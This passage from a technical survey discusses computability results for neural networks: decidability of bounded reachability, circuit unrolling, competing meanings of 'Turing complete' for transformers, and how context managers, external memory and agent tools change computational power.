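With a time limit, reachability becomes decidable, but its difficulty depends on how we write the limit. Bournez and colleagues prove the following for ReLU networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and have at most four neurons per layer:

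| Time limit T | Reachability | What a certificate must cover | What the network can simulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In unary | NP-complete | About as many steps as the problem statement has symbols | A check of an ordinary logical formula |
| In binary | NEXP-complete | Exponentially many steps | A check of an exponentially long formula that a short circuit describes |
| None | RE-complete | A finite but unlimited number of steps | Any program, for as long as it runs |

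When the number of steps is written in unary, the problem statement is already about as long as the list of copies, so the unrolled network has a reasonable size. Its on/off pattern serves as a certificate, as it does for any feed-forward network.

In binary, 1,000,000 takes twenty digits, but the unrolled network has a million copies. Each extra digit doubles the possible number of copies. The unrolled network can therefore be exponentially larger than the statement of the problem, and so can the certificate. The starting point alone may take exponentially many digits to write down, because it encodes a whole tape.

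The reachability problem is hard partly because the starting point is unknown. Bournez and colleagues compare the binary case with deciding whether a Turing machine accepts a given input within T steps. That problem is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. An algorithm can solve it just by running the machine for T steps, but for reachability it must also search for an input that works.

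Allowing approximate answers makes reachability decidable for feed-forward tanh networks, but it doesn't remove these obstacles. Bournez and colleagues consider estimating the lowest output over all starting points and permitted times. They show that even when the estimate can be off by just under ¼, the problem is NP-hard if the time limit T is written in unary, NEXP-hard if T is written in binary, and undecidable if there is no time limit.

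### Turing machines can be unrolled too

Unrolling also works for ordinary computers. Savage (1971), in *Computational Work and Time on Finite Machines*, turned a machine that runs for a set number of cycles into a circuit by copying its logic once for each cycle. A circuit is a loop-free network of gates such as AND, OR and NOT, so it resembles a feed-forward network whose signals are single bits.

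Savage's textbook chapter *Machines with Memory* extends this to Turing machines. For each step, the circuit contains one copy of the machine's rules and a small group of gates for every tape square. Each group keeps its square's symbol unless the head is there, in which case it replaces the symbol with the one given by the rules. In T steps the head can visit at most T + 1 squares, so the circuit's size grows at most in proportion to T². With one bit per square, each group has ten gates, so 1,000 steps need about ten million gates for the tape.

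A program with a time limit thus becomes a series of circuits, one for each input length. If the program always finishes within *n*² steps on inputs of length *n*, an algorithm can write out the circuit for any given *n*. But Cui, Wei and He (2026) point out in *Position* that each circuit handles only one input length. The distinction between a single program and a series of circuits also affects claims about transformers whose size grows with the input.

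Unrolling does not make recurrent networks decidable. If it did, it would also make Turing machines decidable and solve the halting problem. For each T, we can build a circuit that computes whether a machine halts within T steps, but the circuit's output doesn't tell us whether a machine that is still running after T steps will ever halt.

Having one circuit for every input length is a very weak condition. For example, let the circuit for length *n* ignore its input and output 1 if Turing machine number *n* halts on a blank tape, and 0 otherwise. Each circuit is trivial because its output never changes, but no algorithm can produce the whole series, since doing so would solve an undecidable problem.

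Savage's 1971 report also describes a case where one T is enough for all inputs. Suppose a machine has finitely many states, runs until it prints an answer, and eventually prints one from every starting state. Each starting state has its own running time, and the longest of these is a sufficient T. Savage adds a small memory that holds the answer of any run that finishes early. A Turing machine or a network with exact fractions has infinitely many possible starting states, so its running times may have no maximum, as in the countdown.

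### Controllers and continuous services

Engineers can reasonably reply that no deployed system runs forever. If a system acts for a known number of steps, the relevant question is the bounded one about its behavior within those steps, and it helps that this question is decidable.

Suppose a neural controller lands a drone, acting ten times per second for at most a minute. The landing takes at most 600 steps, so a proof that covers 600 steps covers all of it. The unrolled network must include the drone's motion as well as the controller, because each action affects the controller's next input. If together they need 50 ReLU neurons per step, the unrolled network has 30,000 neurons. Current tools may be unable to verify a network that large, but Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out.

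Engineers can also accept a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (2021) describes a method that provides one by testing a sample of input sequences over a time horizon of K steps. The method requires both the physical system and the network that models it to be stable in a sense that ensures, among other things, that bounded inputs keep the state bounded.

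T is harder to choose for a service that runs continuously. A monitoring system that reads 100 measurements per second for ten years takes about 32 billion steps. That number has only 35 binary digits, so the question is short to write down, and it is decidable, but unrolling would require 32 billion copies of the network. A T small enough to unroll would leave most of the system's running time unchecked.

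One solution is to reset the network's state at regular intervals. If the system returns to exactly the same starting state every 1,000 steps, a proof for 1,000 steps covers every period. The reset has to clear everything that could influence later behaviour, including anything the system has stored elsewhere.

Another solution is to find an *inductive invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and that no step can break. Suppose the counter loses half its state at each step:

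*h*ₜ = max(0, ½*h*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ)

With inputs between −3 and 3, the condition "*h* is at most 6" is an invariant. It holds at the start, when *h* is 0, and if *h* is at most 6, the next state is at most 3 + 3 = 6. The state therefore never reaches 16, and the proof needs only one copy of the network.

Jacoby and colleagues automate this approach with invariants that may depend on time. For the original counter, their invariant is that the state before step *t* is at most 3(*t* − 1). The state is therefore at most 12 before the fifth step and at most 15 after it. A feed-forward verifier checks both the invariant and the conclusion on a network with one extra neuron for the time. On speaker-recognition networks, their program was orders of magnitude faster than unrolling.

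But this method can't work for every safe network. If every network that never reaches its target had an invariant that an algorithm could check, we could try all possible invariants one by one while also searching for a run that reaches the target. One of the searches would always succeed, so reachability would be decidable. Reachability is undecidable for networks with exact arithmetic, so some safe ones have no such invariant. Jacoby and colleagues search only for invariants of a few simple forms, and their program stops when it finds a proof, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

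## What do machine-learning papers mean by "Turing complete"?

Researchers have often claimed that transformers, the networks behind most language models, are "Turing complete", but the term has several meanings in machine learning. Only some of them imply that Rice's theorem applies to transformers. If it did apply, no algorithm could decide any non-trivial semantic property of a language model from its weights.

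In the strict sense, a class of devices is Turing complete if, for every Turing machine, some device in the class computes the same function. Cui and colleagues use this definition and point out that each device must accept inputs of unlimited length. Some Turing machines compute partial functions, so some of the devices must also be able to run forever.

People also use the term for other claims about networks:

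- There is a suitable network for each input length, but longer inputs need a different network, with a longer context or more precise numbers. Cui and colleagues call this a scaling family.
- One network handles inputs of every length if its numbers can have unlimited digits.
- One network handles inputs of every length if it can look back over an unlimited amount of text.
- One network can run any program that a user puts in its prompt.
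- Networks are flexible enough to carry out any algorithm that matters in practice.

Informal writing often uses "Turing complete" to mean flexible in practice. The online essay *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random*, for example, describes language models as Turing complete and able to implement any algorithm. Chiang, Rawski and colleagues made fun of such claims in their lecture slides *Transformers and Turing Machines* (2024). They present "Transformers are Turing-complete!!!1" as too informal, then replace it with a narrower statement about transformers that use hardmax attention, have position codes and generate intermediate steps.

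### Generating text one token at a time

Most language models are not encoders but *decoders*, which use a text to choose the next *token*, a word or part of a word. In a decoder, each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The model generates text in a loop:

1. Read the text so far and calculate a score for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Choose the token with the highest score. (Many products instead choose at random, favouring high scores.)
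3. Add this token to the end of the text.
4. Stop if it is a special stop token. Otherwise, return to step 1.

If the decoder never generates the stop token, the loop runs forever, so a decoder can compute a partial function. The tokens that a model generates before its final answer are its *chain of thought*. They serve as working memory because the model can reread them at every later step.

This memory greatly affects which problems a transformer can solve. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results place transformers without a chain of thought in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal analyzed the effect of adding steps in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). Under standard assumptions, if the number of steps grows only with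 the logarithm of the input length, transformers still can't determine whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way streets. If the number grows in proportion to the input length, they can simulate every finite-state machine. With a polynomial number of steps, they solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Simulating every Turing machine requires an unlimited number of steps.

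### Recording a Turing machine's run as text

Jorge Pérez and colleagues gave the first proof that transformers are Turing complete in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019). Their network has a fixed number of neurons and parameters and no external memory. An encoder reads the input, and a decoder generates one token for each step of the Turing machine it simulates. Merrill and Sabharwal adapted the method to decoder-only models, with some changes to the architecture.

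Each generated token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which it moved. To work out the next step, the transformer needs the symbol under the head, which it finds as follows:

1. Add up all the moves so far to find the head's position.
2. Look for the last step at which the machine wrote on that square, and read the symbol from that step's token. If there is no such step, take the symbol from the original input.

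Suppose the head starts on square 0 and moves right, right and left. It is now on square 1, where the machine last wrote at its second step, so the transformer has to retrieve the symbol in the second token.

Attention calculates averages, so it can get the head's position from the average move, which is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3 in this example. After *t* steps, the averages for two neighbouring squares differ by only about 1/*t*. The network therefore needs more digits as the text grows, but logarithmic precision is enough.

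Bhattamishra and colleagues used a different approach in 2020. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that they showed a transformer can simulate a recurrent network and then relied on Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem. Their proof therefore also requires storing whole stacks in the digits of single numbers, which takes far more precision than recording one step per token.

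### The context window as a queue

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) proves that a transformer that stores each number in a fixed number of bits can also simulate a Turing machine. The transformer generates each token from only the last *s* tokens, where *s* is the length of its *context window*. The window works like a queue, because each new token enters at one end and the oldest token drops out at the other.

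A *Post machine* has a finite table of rules and a queue of symbols, and it is as powerful as a Turing machine. At each step, Li and Wang's version removes the oldest symbol and adds a new one that depends on the removed symbol and the machine's state.

For example, a Post machine can add 1 to a binary number written with its lowest digit first, so that 3 is 1, 1, 0. The machine starts in the state "carry". In this state, it changes a 1 to a 0 and keeps carrying, or changes a 0 to a 1 and stops carrying.

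| Window, oldest symbol first | State | Symbol removed | New symbol and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | carry | 1 | 0, carry |
| 1, 0, 0 | carry | 1 | 0, carry |
| 0, 0, 0 | carry | 0 | 1, no carry |
| 0, 0, 1 | no carry | | |

The window now contains 0, 0, 1, which is 4.

A transformer with one layer and one attention head can carry out these steps. Each token contains a symbol and a state. The position code is 2 for the oldest token in the window, 1 for the newest and 0 for the others. The oldest token therefore gets the highest score, so hardmax attention fetches its symbol. The newest token supplies the state, and a small ReLU network looks up the rule and produces the next token.

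To simulate a Turing machine, the queue stores the tape as a loop. The loop turns in only one direction, so when the machine's head moves the other way, the symbols must go almost all the way round. A machine that takes *t* steps and uses *s* squares therefore needs up to about *t* × *s* tokens. But the window only has to be about as long as the used part of the tape, while in the earlier constructions it must hold the entire text. Li and Wang prove that with a window proportional to *s*(*n*) for inputs of length *n*, where *s*(*n*) is at least *n*, these transformers solve exactly the same problems as Turing machines whose memory is proportional to *s*(*n*).

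However, the position code depends on *s*, because it has to mark the token at the far end of the window. For longer inputs, a formula gives a new position code, and the other parameters stay the same. Someone also has to choose *s* before the run starts, and no algorithm can calculate a large enough *s* for every program that halts, just as none can calculate how far to unroll every recurrent network.

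### Softmax attention and counters

These proofs use hardmax attention, but real models use softmax, which spreads its weight more thinly as the text gets longer. If one position in a text of 1,000 tokens scores 2 points higher than all the others, softmax gives it only 0.7% of the weight. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem by multiplying every score by the logarithm of the text's length, which raises the position's weight in this example to 99.9%.

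They simulate *counter machines*, so they also avoid having to locate a tape head, which is difficult with softmax. A counter machine has a few counters, which it can add to, subtract from and test for zero, and it is as powerful as a Turing machine. Each generated token names the rule the machine has just applied, so the transformer can work out a counter's value by counting how often each rule occurs in the text.

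One of their examples checks whether a text contains an even number of *a*'s. The counter starts at the number of *a*'s. The machine subtracts 2 while the counter is positive and accepts when it is zero. With four *a*'s, the transformer generates "subtract", "subtract", "accept". With three, the counter goes from 3 to 1 to −1, no rule applies and the transformer rejects the text.

Without position codes, this method works for properties that don't depend on the order of the letters, but not for recognising palindromes. Jiang and colleagues prove that adding a code for the relative positions of tokens makes it work for every Turing machine.

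They also trained decoders from scratch on five arithmetic tasks, such as recognising prime numbers, with inputs of up to 100 symbols, and tested them on inputs of 201 to 300 symbols. With numbers written as rows of identical letters, accuracy was at least 99.7% on every task. With binary numbers, it was 100% with the relative position code and 0% without it. Transformers can therefore learn such procedures and apply them to inputs up to three times as long as the longest in training, although no experiment can cover every input length.

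### One network for every program

The constructions above use different weights for different Turing machines. *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) constructs a single transformer that can compute every computable function. The prompt contains a program followed by its input, and the transformer generates a record of the program's execution that ends with the answer.

The programs are written for a simple machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s. Each instruction moves a head, writes a bit, jumps to another instruction depending on the scanned bit, or halts. An algorithm can translate any Turing machine into such a program. The method is fairly efficient, because a computation of *t* steps needs at most about *t* log *t* tokens.

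Qiu and colleagues rule out three trivial explanations for this result. The transformer has a finite size, so it can't have memorised infinitely many functions. A finite prompt can't list the answers for infinitely many inputs. The procedures that encode the input and read out the answer can't compute most functions on their own, because they run only in time proportional to the length of the text they process.

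Li and Wang's construction can also run programs from its prompt. If it simulates a universal Turing machine, a single set of weights is enough for every program, apart from the change to the position code.

The table compares the main results. Most of the information on precision and context comes from Cui and colleagues' survey of the literature.

| Result | Attention | Bits per number | Context window | Weights |
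|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues, 2019 and 2021 | Hardmax | Unlimited in 2019, logarithmic in 2021 | All text so far | One set per Turing machine |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Hardmax | Logarithmic | All text so far | One set per Turing machine |
| Qiu and colleagues | Hardmax | Logarithmic | All text so far | One set for all programs |
| Li and Wang | Hardmax | Fixed | Grows with the memory used | One set is enough, but the position code changes |
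| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax, with scores multiplied by log *n* | Unlimited | All text so far | One set per Turing machine |

### Turing completeness or resource bounds?

In every row of the table, something has to grow as the input or the computation gets longer. Cui and colleagues argue that these results therefore don't show that a deployed language model is Turing complete. A deployed model is part of a *fixed system*, in which the weights, context window, precision and procedure for feeding the model text don't change. That procedure strongly affects what the model can compute.

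Cui and colleagues interpret the proofs as *resource bounds*, which show how much context and precision a transformer needs to simulate a given computation. They compare the proofs with Savage's series of circuits, in which no single circuit is universal. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* similarly restates earlier proofs as simulations of a Turing machine on every input for which the machine stays within given time and memory limits.

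Hessameddin Akhlaghpour's blog post *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?* (2023) inspired Cui and colleagues' work but raises different objections. Akhlaghpour reviewed sixteen papers and concluded that five wrongly claim Turing completeness, while eight describe Turing-complete models that differ from transformers in critical ways. He accepts proofs that need growing precision, since a user can always switch to a format with more digits, just as a user can add memory to a computer. In the first version of the post, he argued that transformers can't be Turing complete because a finite-state machine can simulate any of them. He withdrew this argument after learning that the architecture sets no maximum text length.

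The comparison with circuits is also imperfect. A series of circuits can have a different design for each input length, whereas Qiu and colleagues' construction uses the same weights for every input, and only the text and the number of digits grow. If we define a transformer as a device with exact arithmetic and unlimited context, the construction is a single device that satisfies the strict definition. Cui and colleagues are right that nobody has deployed such a device, but that is an objection to the idealisation, not to the proof.

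### Limits of a single softmax transformer

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether one fixed transformer with ordinary softmax attention can simulate a Turing machine on inputs of every length. The paper allows unlimited context and a chain of thought of any length.

Qiao and colleagues prove that no transformer whose numbers have a fixed number of digits can do arithmetic on expressions of every length. Their proof covers any machine whose output keeps changing as part of its input is repeated, as with 1+1, 1+1+1 and 1+1+1+1. The transformer fails on long inputs because rounding makes its position codes, which use sines and cosines, eventually repeat, and turns some very small attention weights into 0. This result is consistent with Li and Wang's theorem, because the position code in their construction changes with the length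 of the window.

With unlimited precision, the problem is that long texts dilute the influence of each token. In a fixed softmax transformer, attention scores stay within fixed limits, so no position in a text of *n* tokens can get more than a constant divided by *n* of the weight. Qiao and colleagues prove that, in a network with *L* layers, changing one token other than the last changes the output scores by at most

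*C* (ln *n*)ᴸ⁻¹ / *n*

where *C* is a constant that depends on the network. With three layers, the fraction (ln *n*)²/*n* is about 0.048 for a text of 1,000 tokens and 0.00019 for a million.

This rules out arithmetic if the transformer has to choose each token *with confidence*, meaning that the winning token's score is always higher than every other score by at least some fixed margin. Two long sums can differ in one digit and have different answers, so at some point the transformer has to generate different tokens for them. Until then, the two texts it has read differ in only one place. If the sums are long enough, its scores for the two texts are too similar for one token to win by the full margin in the first and a different token to do so in the second. The margin matters in practice because many products choose tokens at random according to their scores, so a narrow lead often produces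 the wrong token.

If the transformer always picks the highest-scoring token, this argument fails because even a tiny lead is enough. Qiao and colleagues prove that in this case, under two conditions, training has probability zero of producing a transformer that can do arithmetic on inputs of every length. The trained weights must follow a continuous probability distribution, and the number of different chains of thought that count as valid for an input of length *n* must grow more slowly than roughly √*n*. Such a transformer could still exist, just as whole numbers exist even though a random point on a line has probability zero of being one. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether transformers with unlimited precision are Turing complete without these conditions.

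Their results don't contradict the proofs for hardmax attention or for scores multiplied by the logarithm of the text's length. In those transformers, a single token can get nearly all the weight however long the text is, so the dilution bound doesn't apply.

### The comparison with ordinary computers

People call ordinary computers and programming languages Turing complete even though every physical computer has limited memory. *Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent?* (Noosphere89, 2025) defends this usage with quotations from Akhlaghpour's website. According to this defence, a device is Turing complete if its *description* sets no limit on its memory, even if physics does. A program that multiplies numbers can handle larger ones on a computer with more memory, using the same code, but a finite-state machine that counts to a million needs a new table of rules to count further.

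The commenter jbash replied that the definition requires a machine that never runs out of storage. In jbash's view, the language Lisp is Turing complete, but no Lisp interpreter on a physical computer is, because a large enough list will crash it. Noosphere89 concluded that the two of them were using different definitions. Whether finite hardware makes Rice's theorem irrelevant is a separate question.

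Commenters on *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* had a related dispute. One objected that a transformer can't simulate an unlimited tape even with unlimited resources, because its vectors eventually run out of room for position codes. Another replied that such limits are a technicality with no bearing on what AI systems can do in practice.

This objection concerns the transformer's description, so it doesn't depend on physics. It is correct if each number has a fixed number of bits, because the position codes must then eventually repeat. If precision can grow, whether the objection is correct depends on the construction. Qiu and colleagues' transformer keeps the same weights and rule for calculating position codes, and only needs more digits. If extra digits count as extra memory, as Akhlaghpour believes, this transformer passes Noosphere89's test in the same way as an ordinary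 program. Li and Wang's transformer needs a new position code whenever the window grows, so its description changes.

### Which meanings bring in Rice's theorem?

Rice's theorem requires more than strict Turing completeness. Strict Turing completeness guarantees that a device exists for every computable function, but the theorem also requires an algorithm that finds the device from a program. Richard Friedberg showed in 1958 that an algorithm can list all partial computable functions without repeating any. If we treat each entry in his list as a device, the class is Turing complete in the strict sense. But "computes the same function as device 5" is a non-trivial semantic property, and we can decide it by checking whether the device's number is 5. Rice's theorem fails for this class because no algorithm can translate every program into its place in the list.

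The transformer proofs do provide a translation, since they give a method for writing out the weights for any Turing machine. In the other direction, a Turing machine can reproduce a hardmax transformer's arithmetic if the weights and position codes are fractions. Rice's theorem therefore applies to idealised transformers with exact arithmetic, unlimited context and a stop token. No algorithm can decide from the weights whether such a transformer stops on every prompt, or whether it ever gives a forbidden answer.

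Transformers that must answer within a polynomial number of steps always halt, so Rice's theorem does not fully apply to them. But if their inputs can have any length, it is still undecidable whether such a transformer ever gives a particular answer, as it is for other programs that always halt.

In a scaling family, each network has a fixed context and precision, so it has only finitely many possible inputs and its behaviour is decidable. Undecidability can arise only for questions about the whole family, such as whether any network in it ever gives a forbidden answer. Such questions concern the algorithm that produces the networks, which is an ordinary program. When "Turing complete" informally means flexible in practice, it doesn't make Rice's theorem apply, because practical flexibility doesn't imply that every program has an equivalent network.

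The undecidable questions about Qiu and colleagues' universal transformer concern its prompts rather than its weights, which are fixed. Each program in a prompt defines a function from the text that follows it to the transformer's answer. An algorithm can turn any Turing machine into such a program, so Rice's theorem applies to the programs. For instance, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the transformer will answer "yes" to some text after it. But whether *any* prompt leads to the answer "yes" is a single question about a single network, so it is decidable. Some prompt does, because the transformer can run every program, including one that always prints "yes".

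## How does added memory change what a network can compute?

The proofs that transformers are Turing complete require a context window or numerical precision that can grow. Designers can instead connect an unchanged network to a separate memory, such as a stack, a tape or a folder of files. Whether this system is Turing complete depends on whether the memory can grow and how the network accesses it.

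### From logic gates to finite-state machines

A circuit built only from logic gates has no memory, so its outputs depend only on its current inputs and it computes one fixed function. It needs memory elements to take earlier inputs into account. The simplest is the flip-flop, which holds one bit until the circuit overwrites it. Gates and flip-flops together form a finite-state machine, in which the gates calculate the output and the next state from the current input and the stored bits.

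Suppose a circuit must determine whether a row of bits contains an odd number of 1s. A circuit made only of gates must be larger for longer rows. If we add one flip-flop that starts at 0, a single gate is enough for rows of any length. For each input bit, the gate flips the stored bit if the input is 1 and keeps it if the input is 0. The inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 take the stored bit through 1, 1, 0, 1, and the final 1 means the count is odd.

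A feed-forward network is like a circuit without flip-flops, and a recurrent network is like a circuit with them. The recurrent network

*h*ₜ = max(0, *h*ₜ₋₁ − *x*ₜ) + max(0, *x*ₜ − *h*ₜ₋₁)

does the same job as the one-gate circuit when its inputs are bits. The comparison is older than modern computers. According to Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic (2021), in *Attention is Turing Complete*, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts related on/off neurons to logical formulas in 1943, and Stephen Kleene related neural networks to finite-state machines in 1956.

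A machine with *k* bits of memory has at most 2ᵏ states, so it can't accept exactly the texts that consist of some number of *a*'s followed by equally many *b*'s. With three bits, for example, it has eight states, so at least two of the nine texts made up of 0 to 8 *a*'s must leave it in the same state. If those are the texts with 2 and 7 *a*'s, the machine responds identically to whatever follows them. If it accepts 2 *a*'s followed by 2 *b*'s, it therefore also wrongly accepts 7 *a*'s followed by 2 *b*'s. More bits only postpone the first mistake, so Turing completeness requires a memory that can grow.

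The sets of texts that finite-state machines can recognise are the *regular languages*. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple recurrent networks with a fixed number of bits recognise exactly the regular languages. For any finite-state machine, it constructs an equivalent ReLU network with as many neurons as the number of states times the number of input symbols.

### Counters

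Some recurrent networks have parts that work well as counters. The *LSTM* (long short-term memory), a widely used design, has memory cells that it updates by the formula

*c*ₜ = *f*ₜ*c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ*u*ₜ

The network uses its input and previous state to calculate *f* and *i*, which lie between 0 and 1, and *u*, which lies between −1 and 1. If *f* and *i* are both 1, the cell's value rises or falls by up to 1. If *f* is 1 and *i* is 0, the value stays the same, and if both are 0, it resets to 0. A simpler design, the *GRU* (gated recurrent unit), takes a weighted average of its old value and a new one between −1 and 1, so its value cannot leave that range.

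Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, trained an LSTM and a GRU to recognise strings of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, with up to 100 of each. The LSTM learned to count up for each *a* and down for each *b*, which worked for up to 256 of each. Its counting was slightly inexact, as if it added 0.99 and subtracted 0.98, and the errors accumulated on longer strings. The GRU made mistakes with as few as 39 *a*'s, well within the range of its training examples.

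A network that takes only one step per symbol can't recognise palindromes with a marker in the middle, such as *abbxbba*, even with perfect counters. After 20 symbols, two counters have at most 41² = 1,681 combinations of values. With 100 further states, the network can be in 168,100 different conditions, too few to distinguish the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible first halves. With unlimited time, two counters are enough to simulate any Turing machine, because their numbers can encode stacks.

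Weiss and colleagues describe their LSTMs as having finite precision but treat the counters as unlimited, which is strictly a contradiction. A counter in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gets stuck at 16,777,216, because the format can't store the next integer and adding 1 rounds back down. The LSTM is therefore still a finite-state machine, though on texts of ordinary length it can behave like a machine with unlimited counters.

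### Stacks and tapes

Researchers have also attached separate memories to recurrent networks. The *Neural Turing Machine*, which Alex Graves and colleagues introduced in 2014, uses attention to read and write a bank of memory rows. It is Turing complete only under some assumptions. Pérez and colleagues count it as Turing complete because they allow exact fractions, while *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* (2022) calls it no more powerful than a finite-state machine if its precision is finite.

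Adding a memory bank changes neither answer. With exact fractions, the recurrent network that controls the bank can already simulate a Turing machine without the bank. With a fixed number of bits, a bank of 128 rows of twenty 32-bit numbers adds 81,920 bits, so the total memory is still fixed.

Adding one stack to a finite-state machine gives it unbounded memory but doesn't make it as powerful as a Turing machine. It can check nested structures, such as matching brackets, because each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, which is at the top of the stack. It can't check whether the two halves of a text are identical, because the start of the first half is at the bottom of the stack when the machine has to compare it with the start of the second. An algorithm can decide whether any given machine of this kind accepts at least one text, but no algorithm can decide this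 for every Turing machine.

*Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chung and Siegelmann, 2021) shows how a network can simulate a Turing machine without unlimited precision by using two stacks to represent the tape. Each neuron stores at most *p* tape symbols. The network itself holds only the symbols nearest the head, and the rest are in stacks of additional neurons, one for each side of the tape. For example, if *p* is 3 and the left side contains eight symbols, the network holds the nearest two, and two neurons in the left stack hold three each. When the network runs out of symbols on one side, it pops a neuron off that side's stack. When it has no room for another symbol on one side, it pushes a full neuron onto that side's stack.

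The simulation takes three network steps for each step of the Turing machine. To simulate a small universal machine, the network needs 54 neurons, not counting those in the stacks. If the stacks can't grow, the network can simulate only machines with a limited tape. Chung and Siegelmann conclude that a recurrent network can be Turing-complete only if its precision, its number of neurons or a separate memory can grow.

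| Type of memory | What can grow | What the network can do |
|---|---|---|
| State of a quantised recurrent network | Nothing | Recognise regular languages |
| LSTM cells with a fixed number of bits | Nothing | Recognise regular languages, but count very far |
| Ideal counters, one step per symbol | The counts | Compare numbers of symbols, but not recognise palindromes |
| Neural Turing Machine with fixed bank and precision | Nothing | Recognise regular languages |
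| Finite-state control with one stack | The stack | Check nested structures |
| Chung and Siegelmann's network | Two stacks of neurons | Simulate every Turing machine |
| Recurrent network with exact fractions | The digits of its numbers | Simulate every Turing machine |

A network may be able to represent an algorithm without being able to learn it. Pushing and popping are all-or-nothing operations, so the usual training method, which adjusts weights in small steps, doesn't work directly on Chung and Siegelmann's memory.

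### One transformer with different memories

A language model with a fixed context window of *N* tokens and fixed precision has no growing memory of its own. When a text becomes longer than the window, the program around the model has to choose which tokens the model receives. Cui and colleagues call this program the *context manager*. They show that the same kind of transformer can have very different computational power depending on how the context manager works.

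**Summarising old text.** Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex CLI can replace earlier parts of a conversation with a short summary. Cui and colleagues prove that a system that relies only on such summaries needs no more than a constant amount of memory. Their proof simulates the system with a Turing machine that reads the input once, from left to right:

1. Copy tokens from the input into a work area until it holds *N* − 1 tokens or the input ends.
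2. If there is still room, calculate the model's next token and add it to the work area.
3. If the area is full, add the instruction to summarise, calculate the summary and erase everything else.
4. Repeat until the model generates a stop token.

The work area never holds more than *N* tokens, and computing one token takes a fixed amount of extra space. The machine therefore has finitely many states, so the system can recognise only regular languages.

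This rules out checking whether two strings of any length, given as *x*#*y*, are equal. If a window can have only 1,000 different contents, two of the 1,024 ten-bit strings must leave the same contents behind once the system has read them and the # sign. When one of those two strings then follows the # sign, the system gives the same answer whichever of them came first, and that answer is wrong in one case. Recognising palindromes and checking binary additions are impossible for similar reasons. For a window of 1,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, this argument guarantees a failure only for strings longer than about 15,600 bits.

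The result assumes that the system can't reread its input. The limit doesn't apply to a coding assistant that summarises its conversation but can reopen files, because the files give it another memory.

**Adding output to a queue.** Suppose instead that the whole text forms a queue outside the model. At each step, the model reads the first *N* tokens, the context manager adds the model's output token to the end of the queue, and the first token drops out, so the queue always has as many tokens as the input. Cui and colleagues prove that these systems are exactly as powerful as Turing machines whose memory is proportional to the length of the input. A window of two tokens is enough, because a one-layer transformer can compute any function from pairs of tokens to tokens.

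Such a system can check whether two strings are equal. It can't simulate every Turing machine, so Rice's theorem doesn't fully apply. An algorithm can decide whether the system halts on a given text, because a queue of fixed length has finitely many possible contents. But the text may be a record of a Turing machine's run, as in the tiling proof for transformer encoders, and the system can check that record because doing so takes no more memory than the record itself. So it is undecidable whether such a system accepts any text at all, even though its weights, precision and window are fixed.

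If the model can add two tokens in some steps, the queue can grow, and the system becomes Turing complete. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) translates a universal Turing machine into 2,027 rules for such a queue. Schuurmans and colleagues then wrote a single system prompt with which Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied every rule correctly, always choosing the highest-scoring token. They acknowledge that the queue may seem odd, since a language model learns to predict the token right after its window, not one at the far end of a long text.

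Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, connected the language model Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory that stores values under names. A short program repeatedly fetches the next prompt from memory, inserts stored values, calls the model, and carries out the assignments it finds in the model's output.

The prompts simulate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. Each state has its own prompt, each tape square has its own entry in memory, and a variable *i* holds the position of the head. For instance, if the machine is in state A and scans a 0, the model has to output instructions to write 0, increase *i* by 1 and fetch the prompt for state B. If the machine scans a 1, the model has to output instructions to write 1, increase *i* by 1 and stay in state A. The machine has only thirty combinations of state and symbol,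 so Schuurmans could check that the model handled all of them correctly.

The added memory must be able to grow during the run for the network to simulate every Turing machine. *Neural Paging* (2026) proves a similar theorem for language models with external memory but requires only that the memory grow with the length of the input. That condition is too weak, because no computable function of the input's length bounds the memory use of every program that halts.

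### Agents with simple tools

An *agent* is a system in which a program calls a language model repeatedly and lets it use tools, such as a search function or a file editor. Qiao and colleagues prove that agents are Turing complete even if their transformers have fixed precision. Their agent has two transformers, a decision module and an execution module, which can also be one network with two prompts. It stores the Turing machine's tape in memory as a text, with the machine's state written just before the scanned symbol. Each cycle simulates one step of the machine:

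1. The decision module determines from the memory whether the machine has halted.
2. If it hasn't, a search tool copies the state and the symbols on either side of it.
3. The execution module applies the machine's rule to this short piece and generates a replacement.
4. A replace tool puts the new piece into the memory and adds blanks at both ends of the tape.

Suppose the memory contains 1 0 [2] 1 1, where [2] means that the machine is in state 2, and the rule is to write 0, move right and switch to state 5. The search tool copies 0 [2] 1, the execution module generates 0 0 [5], and the memory becomes 1 0 0 [5] 1.

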